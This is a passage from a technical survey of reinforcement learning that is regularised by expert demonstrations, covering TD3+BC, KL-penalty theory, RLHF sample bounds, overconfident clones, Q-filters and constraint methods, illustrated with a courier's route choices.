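On 15 D4RL datasets, TD3+BC scored a total of 979, against 595 for cloning and 975 for Fisher-BRC, a far more complicated algorithm. Training took 39 minutes, compared with over four hours for CQL, another leading method. TD3+BC never did worse than cloning, even on the expert data where BRAC had collapsed. It did poorly when the data were not worth imitating, scoring 10 on recordings of a random policy for the HalfCheetah robot, against 32 for Fisher-BRC. Performance also fell on some tasks when Fujimoto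 and Gu changed the constant from 2.5 to 1 or 4, and the trained policies varied considerably between episodes, as they did with the other offline methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

Many commercial logs have a simpler structure, called a contextual bandit. For example, a shop's website recommends a product to a customer and records whether the customer buys it, and the recommendation has little effect on who arrives next. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy, 2019) studies how to learn a better policy from such logs.

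The standard tool estimates a new policy's value by multiplying each logged reward by π(a|x)/μ(a|x), where π and μ are the probabilities that the new policy and the old system choose action a in context x. According to *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), a significant share of the research has focused on this tool. If the old system chose a product once in a thousand times, the estimate for a policy that always recommends it multiplies the few logged rewards by a thousand and becomes very noisy. The calculation also requires μ, which engineers often never stored.

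Ma and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound on this estimate and add an imitation term. An elementary inequality shows how such a bound can work without μ. For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z. If rewards are never negative, it follows that

r · π/μ ≥ r · (1 + log π − log μ).

The policy does not affect log μ, so maximising the right-hand side only requires maximising r · log π(a|x) over the log. Adding a likelihood penalty with weight λ turns this into

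Σ (r + λ) · log π(a|x).

In this simple form, imitation means adding λ to every logged reward. With λ = 0, the policy copies only the choices that earned a reward, in proportion to that reward. With a very large λ, it copies everything, as an ordinary clone does. At the junction with λ = 0.25, each main-road trip has weight 0.25 and each back-street trip 1.25, so the agent takes the back street 36% of the time. An action absent from the log keeps zero probability, even though the penalty is of the likelihood type, because the reward term here also depends on the log. Ma and colleagues also connect the imitation term to the variance of the standard estimate, since the further a policy moves from the logged one, the less reliably the log can be used to estimate how good it is.

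### A clone as a source of reward

Under a reverse-KL penalty, the clone's log-probability acts as part of the agent's reward. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) asked whether this log-probability could serve as the whole reward when the task provides none.

Their argument runs the one-step solution backwards. Suppose the learned policy is already available, namely the clone, and let the reference be an uninformed one, u, that gives every action the same probability. Solving for the reward gives

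r(s, a) = λ · log( π_clone(a|s) / u(a|s) ),

plus a term that is the same for every action in the state. In a task with many steps, the leftover terms have exactly the form of potential-based shaping, so dropping them does not change the best policy.

For the courier, u gives each road ½. The reward is then λ · log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59λ, for the main road and λ · log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61λ, for the back street. An agent that maximises this reward with a KL penalty of weight λ toward u takes the main road 90% of the time, as the clone does. The reward therefore matches the starting policy from the first step. In adversarial methods such as Ho and Ermon's, an untrained classifier can make a good clone worse before the classifier has learned to give useful rewards.

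When the penalty toward u has the same weight, λ, as in the reward, the clone is already optimal for its own reward and further training achieves nothing. With a smaller penalty, familiar streets have positive value, since the agent can collect 0.59λ by choosing as the courier did. An unfamiliar street has no value if the clone reverts to equal probabilities there, so the agent has an incentive to return to familiar ones. Ordinary neural networks do not reliably revert, and may strongly favour one action in states unlike any in their data. Watson and colleagues therefore used networks designed to return to the uninformed policy away from the demonstrations.

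### The penalties compared

| Method | What it compares | On whose states | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD | The Q-value of the expert's action with all others, plus a margin | The expert's | Demonstrations with rewards; practice in the environment |
| DAPG | The learned policy's probabilities with the demonstrated actions | The expert's | Demonstrated states and actions; practice in the environment |
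| BRAC | The learned policy with a clone, by reverse KL or another divergence | Those in the record | A record with rewards; a clone that gives reliable probabilities |
| AWAC | The learned policy with recorded actions, weighted by advantage | Those in the replay buffer, from both expert and agent | A record with rewards; a critic; no clone |
| POfD | How often agent and expert visit each state-action pair | Both | Demonstrated states and actions; a classifier; practice in the environment |
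| TD3+BC | The learned action with the recorded one, by squared distance | Those in the record | A record with rewards and continuous actions |
| Ma and colleagues | The learned policy with logged actions, alongside a reward-based objective | Logged contexts | Logs with non-negative rewards; the old system's probabilities are optional |
| Coherent Soft Imitation Learning | A clone with an uninformed policy, as a reward | Those in the agent's training data | Demonstrations without rewards; further data, online or offline |

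## What can be proved about learning with the penalty?

The experiments with DAPG, AWAC and similar algorithms show that demonstrations speed up learning on particular tasks, but not how many demonstrations are enough, how large λ should be, or how much practice a demonstration saves. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* answers these questions for problems simple enough to analyse.

The learner first clones the expert's policy from N demonstrations. It then practises in the environment with the true reward and a reverse-KL penalty for deviating from the cloned policy. Each episode lasts H steps, with an undiscounted reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its final policy has an expected return within ε of the best possible. Its sample complexity is the number of practice episodes it needs to succeed.

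The results cover two kinds of problem, finite and linear. A finite problem has S states and A actions, and nothing the agent learns in one state carries over to another. A linear problem may have any number of states, but each state-action pair has a known list of d features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features.

### Distance over a whole episode

The analysis needs a KL divergence for complete episodes. The trajectory KL adds up the divergences at each step:

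KL_traj(π ‖ π′) = E_π [ Σ KL( π(·|s_h) ‖ π′(·|s_h) ) ],

where the sum runs over the H steps and E_π is the average over episodes that π generates. If a clone differs from the courier by 0.01 at each of ten junctions on the courier's route, the trajectory KL is 0.1. It also equals the ordinary KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes. Both policies face the same environment, so the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio.

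The penalty is a divergence with the learner as its first argument, but the clone's error is measured in the theory with the expert as the first argument. That error therefore depends only on the states the expert visits, which the demonstrations cover.

### How many demonstrations a clone needs

For finite problems the clone is the smoothed one from the junction example. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

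KL_traj(expert ‖ clone) ≤ 6SAH · log(2e⁴N) · log(12HN²/δ) / N + 18AH/N.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is of order SAH/N, because a policy that can change from step to step consists of SAH probabilities, and each adds an error of order 1/N. For linear problems, d replaces SA in the main term.

The paper proves that no other way of estimating the expert's policy can do much better. For any estimator, there is some expert for which the average error is at least of order SAH/N, again up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses an environment where actions don't affect the next state, so the only difficulty is estimating many probabilities from limited data.

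The bound's constants are too large for planning an actual project. Take a city with 100 junctions, four possible turns and trips of 20 turns, so that SAH is 8,000. The ratio SAH/N falls to 0.1 at 80,000 demonstrations, but the full bound, with a 10% chance of failure, falls to 0.1 only at nearly 600 million. The bound is useful for showing that doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the error.

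### From a good clone to a good policy

The central theorem turns this error into a guarantee about return, and its proof takes only a few lines. Write V(π) for the expected return of π, V* for the best possible return, and

J(π) = V(π) − λ · KL_traj(π ‖ clone)

for the penalised objective. Suppose that practice produces a policy π_RL whose penalised objective is within ε_RL of the maximum. It then scores at least as well as the expert's own policy would, minus ε_RL. Since the penalty is never negative,

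V(π_RL) ≥ J(π_RL) ≥ J(expert) − ε_RL = V(expert) − λ · KL_traj(expert ‖ clone) − ε_RL.

If the expert's return is within ε_E of V*, it follows that

V* − V(π_RL) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + λ · KL_traj(expert ‖ clone).

The loss is at most the expert's own gap, plus the optimisation error, plus λ times the cloning error.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* chooses λ to make the last two terms equal. With an optimisation error of 0.05 and a cloning error of 0.1, this gives λ = 0.5, and the learned policy's return is at most 0.1 below the expert's. If more demonstrations halve the cloning error to 0.05, λ can double to 1 without weakening the guarantee.

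Cloning alone has a much weaker guarantee. A clone at trajectory KL k from the expert falls short of the expert's return by at most H·√(k/2). In the city with 20-turn trips, k = 0.1 allows a shortfall of about 4.5 out of a maximum return of 20. The penalised learner reduces that shortfall to 0.1 by practising.

### How much practice it takes

A larger λ makes the penalised problem easier to learn. In the one-step problem, a policy π falls short of the penalised optimum q by exactly λ · KL(π ‖ q). Suppose that λ is 0.5, the courier takes the back street on 10% of mornings, and the agent estimates the back street's reward as 1.1 when it is really 1. The agent then takes the back street 50% of the time instead of 45%, and falls short by 0.0025. If the estimate is 1.05, the shortfall is about 0.0006, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

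An error of size e in the estimated values generally causes a loss of order e²/λ. Estimates from n episodes have errors of order 1/√n, so the loss falls as 1/(λn), and reaching a loss of ε takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/(λε). Without the penalty, the agent picks the road with the higher estimate. A small error can then make it always take the worse road, which causes a loss of order e, so the number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε².

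For a finite problem, the paper's algorithm, UCBVI-Ent+, needs at most about H⁵S²A/(λε) episodes, and its counterpart for linear problems at most about H⁵d²/(λε). Doubling λ halves both bounds. An earlier algorithm, UCBVI-Ent, had a guarantee of order 1/ε² even with the penalty, so demonstrations would not have provably reduced the number of episodes needed. The reduction therefore requires both the penalty and an algorithm that exploits the shape of the penalised objective.

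The theorem's rule for λ, combined with a cloning error of order SAH/N, sets λ at about Nε/(SAH). Substituting this into the practice bounds gives the final rates:

| Problem | Practice with N demonstrations | Practice without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | H⁶S³A²/(Nε²) | order 1/ε², times powers of S, A and H |
| Linear | H⁶d³/(Nε²) | order 1/ε², times powers of d and H |

These bounds omit logarithmic factors. Demonstrations divide the amount of practice required by N, but they don't change its dependence on ε, so halving the target error still quadruples the bound.

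The powers of H and S offset much of the gain. An appendix to the paper implies a rate of roughly H³SA/ε² for learning a finite problem from scratch. The bound with demonstrations is smaller only when N exceeds H³S²A, which is 320 million in the city above. Both rates are upper bounds that may be far above the true ones, so the comparison doesn't show that a few demonstrations are useless. DAPG learned its hand tasks with 25 demonstrations, but the theorem doesn't explain that success. A simulated hand has a continuum of states, and a neural network generalises across them in ways that neither a table of separate states nor a fixed list of features captures.

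### When the expert is poor

The bound includes the expert's gap ε_E in full, and neither practice nor more demonstrations reduce it. If the expert is poor, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will not end up much worse than the expert.

The rule for λ can also make matters worse, because an accurate clone leads to a very large penalty weight even when the expert is bad. Suppose the courier took the main road on all 1,000 recorded mornings, although taking the back street earns 1 more. The smoothed clone differs from the courier by a KL divergence of 0.001. With an optimisation error of 0.05, the rule sets λ to 50, and the optimal penalised agent takes the back street about one morning in a thousand. Its loss is almost 1, which is still within the theorem's bound of 1.1.

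The proof doesn't actually require an expert, however. Any other policy can stand in the expert's place, including the optimal one, and this gives a second bound:

V* − V(π_RL) ≤ ε_RL + λ · KL_traj(optimal policy ‖ clone).

We can compare the two bounds at the original junction. The courier takes the back street on 10% of mornings, so the expert's gap is 0.9, and the optimal policy's KL divergence from the courier's is 2.30. Suppose the clone is exact and the optimisation is perfect.

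| Penalty weight λ | Actual loss | Bound through the expert | Bound through the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The bound through the optimal policy is a reason to prefer a small λ, provided that the clone gives the optimal actions a reasonable probability. The bound through the expert is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the choice. Designers who distrust the expert can lower λ, but the practice bound then grows in proportion to 1/λ.

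### What the other assumptions require

The inequality for the loss also holds for neural networks and continuous actions, as long as some procedure finds a policy close to the penalised optimum. With discrete actions, designers can bound the cloning term, which is no larger than the clone's average negative log-probability on fresh demonstrations, summed over each episode. They have no comparable check on the optimisation error, because they don't know the best achievable value of the penalised objective.

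In finite and linear problems, optimism keeps the optimisation error small. The algorithm UCBVI-Ent+ estimates every transition probability and adds a bonus to the Q-values that is larger where data are scarce. It then computes the best penalised policy for these inflated values. In most episodes it follows this policy except at one randomly chosen step, where it takes the action whose value is least certain. It stops when its upper and lower estimates are close enough.

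Deep reinforcement learning does not follow this procedure. Neural networks don't provide reliable confidence intervals for rarely tried actions, and policy-gradient methods such as DAPG explore mainly through the randomness of the policy. If such an agent never reaches the reward, its optimisation error stays large and the theorem guarantees very little.

The linear results also require the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action to be a linear function of the features, apart from a normalising term, with weights of limited size. Such an expert gives every action some probability, so a deterministic expert, who always makes the same choice at the same junction, doesn't satisfy the condition.

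### Learning from preferences

Designers often have no reward function to give the agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm infers one from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* extends its analysis to RLHF. The learner clones the expert, generates pairs of episodes with the clone, and receives a judgement of which episode in each pair is better. It fits a reward function to these judgements by maximum likelihood, then trains on that reward with a KL penalty toward the clone. This is a simplified version of a common way to train language models, in which supervised fine-tuning produces the clone.

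The analysis assumes that people prefer one episode to another with a probability that depends only on the difference between their true returns. In the usual model, a difference of 1 makes people choose the better episode 73% of the time. The practice bound is then the same as with a known reward, H⁶S³A²/(Nε²) for finite problems and H⁶d³/(Nε²) for linear ones. The expert has to be within ε/15 of optimal, and both sets of data have to be large enough. Up to logarithms and constants, the conditions for a finite problem are

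- at least ζSA/ε comparisons, and
- at least H²SA/ε demonstrations.

For a linear problem, d replaces SA in both.

The argument needs both conditions because the fitted reward is accurate only for the kinds of episode that people compared. The clone generated those episodes, and the penalty keeps the learner near the clone. Theoretical methods for fixed preference data usually need explicit pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward where data are scarce, but here the KL penalty serves that purpose.

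The factor ζ measures how little information a comparison provides when one episode is far better than the other. People then choose the better one almost every time, whether the gap in return is 15 or 20, so their choices say little about its size. In the usual preference model, ζ is about e^H when returns can differ by up to H, the number of steps in an episode, which gives about 22,000 for ten steps and 485 million for twenty. The required number of comparisons can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task, unless total returns stay within a narrow range.

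It is also uncertain how often the preferences are worth collecting. With as many demonstrations as the theorem requires, cloning a deterministic expert already brings the learner within order ε of optimal, and reward learning adds nothing. According to the paper, the benefit comes when the expert is both random and suboptimal, because its analysis then guarantees only order √ε for cloning. That guarantee may be too pessimistic. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, credit Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) with an average imitation error of order 1/N in finite problems, even for random experts. If this result also covers suboptimal experts, imitation alone would get within order ε on average in finite problems, and the argument for adding preferences would be stronger in problems with too many states to list.

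### Two more results with a true reward

POfD, which rewards an agent for visiting the same state-action pairs as the expert, comes with a guarantee of a different kind. Kang and colleagues bounded the improvement from a single policy update. They assume that, early in training, the expert's actions have a higher advantage than the agent's by at least some margin Δ. The return of the updated policy is then at least

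L + Δ/(1 − γ) − 8γβM_E/(1 − γ)² − 2γαM/(1 − γ)².

L estimates the new policy's return from the states the old policy visited. The last term is a standard deduction for taking a large step. In it, α is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and M is the largest absolute advantage under the agent's policy. The two middle terms come from the demonstrations. One adds Δ/(1 − γ), and the other subtracts an amount that grows with β, the agent's largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert in any state. M_E is the expert's counterpart of M.

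The bound is demanding at typical values. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.1 and M_E = 1, the gain is 10 and the loss is 79,200β, so the bound guarantees that the demonstrations help only if β is below about 0.00013. An agent that close to the expert in every state would be unlikely to trail it by 0.1. The theorem supports the idea that staying near a better policy helps, but it does not predict how much. It also does not match the algorithm exactly, since Kang and colleagues prove the bound for the worst state, while POfD matches average visit frequencies. Once the agent has caught up with the expert, the assumed margin disappears and the guarantee no longer applies.

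Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how much reward a learner loses while practising under a KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues, who build on that work, report that the cumulative regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. Regret is the total shortfall, over all episodes so far, from the best policy for the objective. In many learning problems without a penalty, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. After 10,000 episodes, the square root is 100 and the logarithm is about 9, ignoring constants. The result holds for broad classes of value functions, not just those stored as tables, again because the loss from a small error in value is proportional to the square of the error. The algorithm still explores by optimism.

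This regret compares the agent with the policy that does best on the *penalised* objective. At the junction with λ = 0.5, an agent that takes the back street on 45% of mornings has no regret, although it earns 0.45 and could earn 1. Learning the penalised objective quickly is useful only to the extent that the objective is the right one.

### Imitation without a reward

Some of the newest theory concerns learners that never see the task's reward. Their goal is to match the expert, so these results cannot show when a learner will surpass the expert.

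Zhou and colleagues analysed adversarial imitation, the approach that POfD builds on, in which the agent's only reward is a learned one that distinguishes its behaviour from the expert's. Their algorithm adds a KL penalty toward a reference policy, which may be a clone of the expert, and a penalty proportional to the square of the learned reward's values. In each episode, the algorithm plans optimistically for the current learned reward, runs the resulting policy once, and uses that episode and the demonstrations to adjust the reward.

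After K episodes of practice and with N demonstrations, the imitation error is of order 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithms and factors for the problem's complexity. The number of demonstrations and episodes needed to reach an error of ε therefore grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for similar methods without the two regularisers. For an error of 0.01, that means about 100 with the regularisers and 10,000 without them, ignoring constants. The faster rate holds even if the expert acts randomly.

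The two rates are for different errors, though. The slower rate is for the gap in return between expert and agent, while the faster one is for a gap that includes both regularisers, with their strengths held fixed. Zhou and colleagues point out that their result is compatible with known lower bounds for ordinary imitation, and it does not guarantee the same rate for the gap in return alone.

The case for letting a learner question the expert during training has also become less clear. DAgger's original justification was that cloning errors compound with the square of the episode's length. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate a newer result by Foster and colleagues for a deterministic expert who belongs to a known set of B candidate policies. After N demonstrations, the clone's return falls short by at most about R · log B / N, where R is the largest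 possible return. This bound does not depend separately on the episode's length. The older bound starts from an error rate per step, while the newer analysis considers whole trajectories. A clone rarely departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, and when it does, it loses at most R in that episode. If methods are compared by the number of labelled trajectories they use, no interactive method can improve on cloning in general.

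Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. STAGGER, their variant of DAgger, runs the current policy, picks one state from the episode at random, and asks the expert what to do there. With n such labels, the shortfall is at most of order μH · log B / n, where μ bounds the loss from one wrong action, as u did in DAgger's guarantee. If an interactive label costs C times as much as one recorded step of a demonstration, cloning has a bound of order RH · log B / (Cn) for the same money. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. For example, if an episode can earn 1,000 and the expert can always recover from a mistake with a loss of 10, an interactive label can cost many times more than a recorded one and still be worth buying. On simulated robots, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier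 tasks.

Interaction may have a second benefit when the learner is a smaller network than the expert and cannot reproduce its policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm, OVI, that only needs to be able to represent the expert's Q-values, which can be much simpler than the policy. For example, if a courier chooses between two equally fast streets according to the day of the week, a cloned policy has to learn which street goes with which day, but the Q-values are the same for both streets. OVI queries the expert for actions in the states the learner visits and learns one time step after another. Viano and colleagues also prove that no method using recorded demonstrations alone can succeed as efficiently under the same assumption.

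In OVI's guarantee, the number of questions grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε takes up to sixteen times as many. OVI still did better in small control tasks than cloning, DAgger and a value-based method without interaction, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

A learner with a KL penalty faces the same difficulty if its reference policy comes from a network that is too small. The cloning error KL_traj(expert ‖ clone) then stops falling as demonstrations accumulate. λ can grow only as fast as this error shrinks, so more demonstrations no longer reduce the amount of practice the theorem requires.

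## When does the penalty hold learning back, and what corrects it?

An online reverse-KL penalty applies in every state the agent visits, including states far from any demonstration, where even a clone that fits its data almost perfectly can steer the agent badly. A better-fitted reference policy corrects this, but it doesn't help when the expert performs poorly, because an accurate clone reproduces the expert's mistakes. Designers then need a way to weaken, limit or replace the expert's influence as the agent improves.

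### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint torques, the clone is usually a neural network that outputs a bell curve for each state, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². If the agent's own bell curve has mean μ and variance σ², the divergence at that state is

KL = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½.

The clone's variance is in the denominator, so when the clone is confident, every departure from it incurs a large penalty. The derivative with respect to μ is (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², which, multiplied by λ, gives the strength of the pull toward the clone's mean action. If the agent's mean is 0.1 away from the clone's, the pull before multiplying by λ is 10 when the clone's variance is 0.01 and 100 when it is 0.001.

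In the earlier steering example, the ideal angle was 1, the expert's was 0, and a squared penalty of weight β left the agent at 1/(1 + β). A clone with variance σ₀² has the same effect as a squared penalty of weight β = λ/(2σ₀²). With λ = 0.02, a variance of 0.01 leaves the agent halfway to the ideal angle, while a variance of 0.001 leaves it less than a tenth of the way there.

A strong pull toward the clone makes sense where the demonstrations are consistent. However, Rudner, Lu and colleagues found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) that neural-network clones also become confident where they have no data. In a simulated door-opening task, the clone's variance was fairly small along the expert's trajectories and almost zero away from them, where it kept falling as cloning continued. The cloning objective doesn't require high variance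 in states missing from the demonstrations. The penalty therefore pulls the agent hardest toward the clone's mean action where that action is least reliable.

To isolate the effect of low variance, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference policy's mean actions, which achieved 60% of optimal performance. They then set the policy's variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state and trained agents on simulated robots. At lower variances, the penalty and the gradients became very large, training became unstable, and returns stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

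This test doesn't fully separate overconfidence from an excessive penalty weight. The pull is λ(μ − μ₀)/σ₀², so cutting a constant variance to a tenth strengthens it as much as multiplying λ by ten, and designers could presumably undo much of the damage by lowering λ. That doesn't work when the clone's confidence varies wrongly across states, because a λ small enough for the states with collapsed variance would leave almost no guidance near the demonstrations.

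### A clone whose uncertainty grows with distance

As a remedy, Rudner and colleagues propose cloning the expert with a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process predicts the action in a new state by comparing that state with every demonstrated one. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and returns to a high default far from all of them. The penalty therefore keeps the agent close to the expert's behaviour near the demonstrations and leaves it mostly free elsewhere. Watson and colleagues chose their networks with a similar aim.

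On the door task, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success, the agent reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, which uses no explicit clone, needed about four times as many interactions. On three simulated walking and running robots, the method also learned faster than BRAC and reached higher final performance. Both used the same actor-critic algorithm but different kinds of clone.

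The most informative experiment gave every reference policy the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and changed only the variance. This removed any advantage the Gaussian process might have had from predicting better actions. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including those from two common techniques for estimating a network's uncertainty, its success rate never exceeded about 20% and eventually declined.

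The low figure is surprising because the agent could have copied the reference policy without penalty. An agent that did so would have opened the door most of the time, even with some loss from random variation around the mean. The best policy for the penalised objective can't have a lower return than the reference policy, so the problem was the optimisation, which failed to find even the reference policy.

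Every neural-network reference policy in these experiments already had a floor of about 0.01 on its variance. This stops the divergence from becoming infinite, but the policy's variance is still almost as low in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones, so the penalty keeps pulling the agent toward a poor guess. The variance has to rise with distance from the data. Adding a term that favours wider distributions during cloning didn't prevent the collapse either, and averaging several networks didn't fully prevent it. Distributions with heavier tails than a bell curve reduced the instability without removing it.

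The Gaussian process also needed few demonstrations. On the HalfCheetah running robot, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15. With all 15, the neural-network techniques for estimating uncertainty were competitive, so the choice of clone matters most when data are scarce. Using fewer demonstrations also makes training faster, because the time needed to evaluate the clone's density grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. On HalfCheetah, this evaluation lengthened a round of training from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 recorded steps, and to 47 with 15,000.

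### How strongly should a flawed expert count?

Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, measured the effect of a fixed reverse-KL penalty when the demonstrations are poor. They cloned the demonstrations, then trained with different values of λ on two simulated robots (HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper), a robot arm reaching for targets, and a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that must reach a given orientation. A standard feedback controller supplied the demonstrations for the arm and the aircraft.

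| Penalty weight λ | HalfCheetah, return | Hopper, return | Arm, return | Aircraft, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 4,967 | 1,673 | −42.7 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 5,709 | 2,619 | −41.6 | 16.4% |
| 0.1 | 6,690 | 2,642 | −10.4 | 22.5% |
| 0.01 | 7,392 | 2,047 | −2.9 | 36.2% |
| 0.001 | 7,411 | 1,626 | −3.0 | 38.3% |

At λ = 1, the arm and the aircraft barely differed from their clones. Lowering λ helped the arm, the aircraft and HalfCheetah, but Hopper at λ = 0.001 did no better than its clone and varied widely between runs. The aircraft's success rate also fell back to 27% at λ = 0.0001. Weakening the penalty can therefore remove useful guidance even when the expert is imperfect. The best weight differed by a factor of about a hundred between tasks.

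Gong and colleagues also prove that staying close to the expert limits improvement. If the reward depends only on states, the average reward per step can differ from the expert's by at most the largest reward times √(2·H·KL), where H is the number of steps and KL is the average divergence per step. The bound is very loose for long tasks. With 1,000 steps and a divergence of 0.06, it allows a difference of about 11 times the largest reward, although two averages can never differ by more than twice the largest reward. The measurements support the claim that a heavy penalty limits improvement much more strongly than the theorem does.

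### Weakening the expert on a schedule

The simplest correction is to shrink λ during training, as DAPG does, but a schedule doesn't necessarily beat a fixed weight. In the main comparison by Gong and colleagues, a decaying penalty scored 6,850 on HalfCheetah, 2,587 on Hopper and −9.3 on the arm, all within the variation between runs of the fixed penalty at λ = 0.1. On the aircraft, the decaying penalty succeeded in 30% of attempts and the fixed one in 38%. Smaller fixed weights did better than the schedule on HalfCheetah and the arm, scoring 7,411 and −2.9. A badly chosen starting value or decay rate can hurt performance more than the decay helps.

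A more drastic schedule imitates first and then switches to reward alone. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) presents LOKI, which runs K rounds of interactive imitation, as in DAgger, and then an ordinary policy-gradient method with no expert term.

LOKI draws K at random from a chosen range because this kind of imitation improves the policy on average over many rounds but not in every round, so a fixed K might stop it on a bad one. Policy-gradient updates improve the policy each time if the steps are small enough and there is little noise, but the result depends heavily on where they start. Cheng and colleagues prove that with a suitably random K, LOKI performs about as well as if the policy-gradient phase had started from the expert's own policy. It can then do much better than a suboptimal expert, whereas imitation alone generally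 can't do better than a one-step improvement on the expert, meaning the policy that picks the best action in each state assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Cheng and colleagues' simulations agreed with the theory.

As with DAgger, the main drawback is that the expert has to stay available. Human demonstrators can rarely answer in every state the learner reaches, so the expert is often another algorithm, such as a planner with more computing power.

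Switching also fails if the agent has no sound value estimates by then. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, cloned demonstrations of a robot arm stacking blocks and then started reinforcement learning. The critic was still untrained, and its arbitrary estimates destroyed the cloned policy in the first round of updates. Training the critic on recorded data beforehand didn't solve the problem. LOKI avoids it by estimating advantages from the learner's own attempts throughout the imitation phase.

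### Ignoring demonstrations one at a time

A schedule weakens good and bad demonstrations together. The Q-filter that Nair and colleagues devised instead decides separately for each demonstrated step. For an agent that outputs a single action π(s), the imitation loss is

Σ (π(s) − a)², over demonstrated steps where Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)).

Here a is the demonstrated action. The loss applies only where the critic gives the demonstrated action a higher value than the agent's own. If the critic gives the courier's main road a value of 0 and the back street a value of 1, the loss is zero at that junction for an agent that takes the back street. At junctions where the critic still gives the courier's choice the higher value, the loss applies in full. DQfD's margin loss continues to apply even after the agent has found a better road.

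The experiments used a simulated robot arm and 100 human demonstrations per task, recorded in virtual reality. Learning to push a block to a target was four times as fast as with a strong method that used no demonstrations. Learning to slide a puck to a target was twice as fast, although only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations had succeeded. When rewarded only for a finished tower, the arm stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% both for cloning alone and for cloning followed by reinforcement learning. With six blocks, it succeeded in only 4% of attempts even when rewarded for each block in place, but this rose to 32% when some training episodes started from states in the demonstrations.

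Those figures are for the whole method, which also replayed the demonstrations and relabelled failed attempts as successes at reaching a different goal. The evidence for the filter alone is weaker. Without it, the arm took longer to learn to stack three blocks, but the results were mixed for taller towers. Nair and colleagues ran only two random seeds for four and five blocks and one for six. They suggest that the reward for each block already guided the agent well, so it relied less on the demonstrations and was harmed less by their flaws.

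The filter is only as good as the critic. If the critic overestimates the agent's own action, the filter switches off a correct demonstration at the moment the agent needs it. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) reduces this risk by requiring a clear advantage before it drops a demonstration. The loss stays active as long as

Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε · |Q(s, π(s))|.

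With ε = 0.1 and an agent's action valued at 10, the penalty uses the demonstration until the demonstrated action's value falls to 9. A larger ε protects against errors in the critic but keeps slightly worse demonstrations in the penalty for longer.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

A penalty lowers the agent's objective for every departure from the expert, however small. A constraint allows departures up to some distance d without penalty. If the expert is a courier who takes the back street on 10% of mornings, and distance is measured by KL divergence, an agent limited to d = 1 ends up taking the back street on 69% of mornings. With any d of at least 2.30, it takes the back street every time, and the demonstrations no longer reduce its reward.

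Unlike the penalised solution, this one doesn't depend on the size of the reward. An agent goes all the way to the limit whether it gains 0.01 or 1 from the back street. Designers no longer have to match λ to the scale of the rewards, but a trivial gain now leads to as large a departure as an important one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses such a constraint on the difference between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures. While the difference exceeds the limit, the algorithm prioritises reducing it. Once within the limit, the agent follows the reward alone, and the demonstrations affect it only if an update would take it outside. If the limit is wide enough to include the best policy, the constrained problem has the same solution as the original one.

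Nobody knows in advance how wide the limit should be. On HalfCheetah, Jing and colleagues found that a large fixed limit made the demonstrations almost useless, while a very small one reduced the final return. So they start with a small limit and multiply it by 1 + ε after every update. With ε = 0.001, the limit doubles about every 693 updates. Within a reasonable range, the exact value of ε made little difference to the results, and a growing limit did better overall than a fixed one.

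In the main tests, the agent received a single imperfect demonstration and a reward only when it reached a milestone, such as covering a certain distance. Scores on Ant, a four-legged robot, show how much the methods differed when measured by the robot's original, more detailed reward.

| Method | Score on Ant |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator | 1,942 |
| Reward only, no demonstrations | −2,333 |
| Imitation only | 968 |
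| Cloning, then reward only | −5,377 |
| POfD | −69 |
| Fixed penalty | −3,711 |
| Decaying penalty | −117 |
| Constraint with a growing limit | 2,646 |

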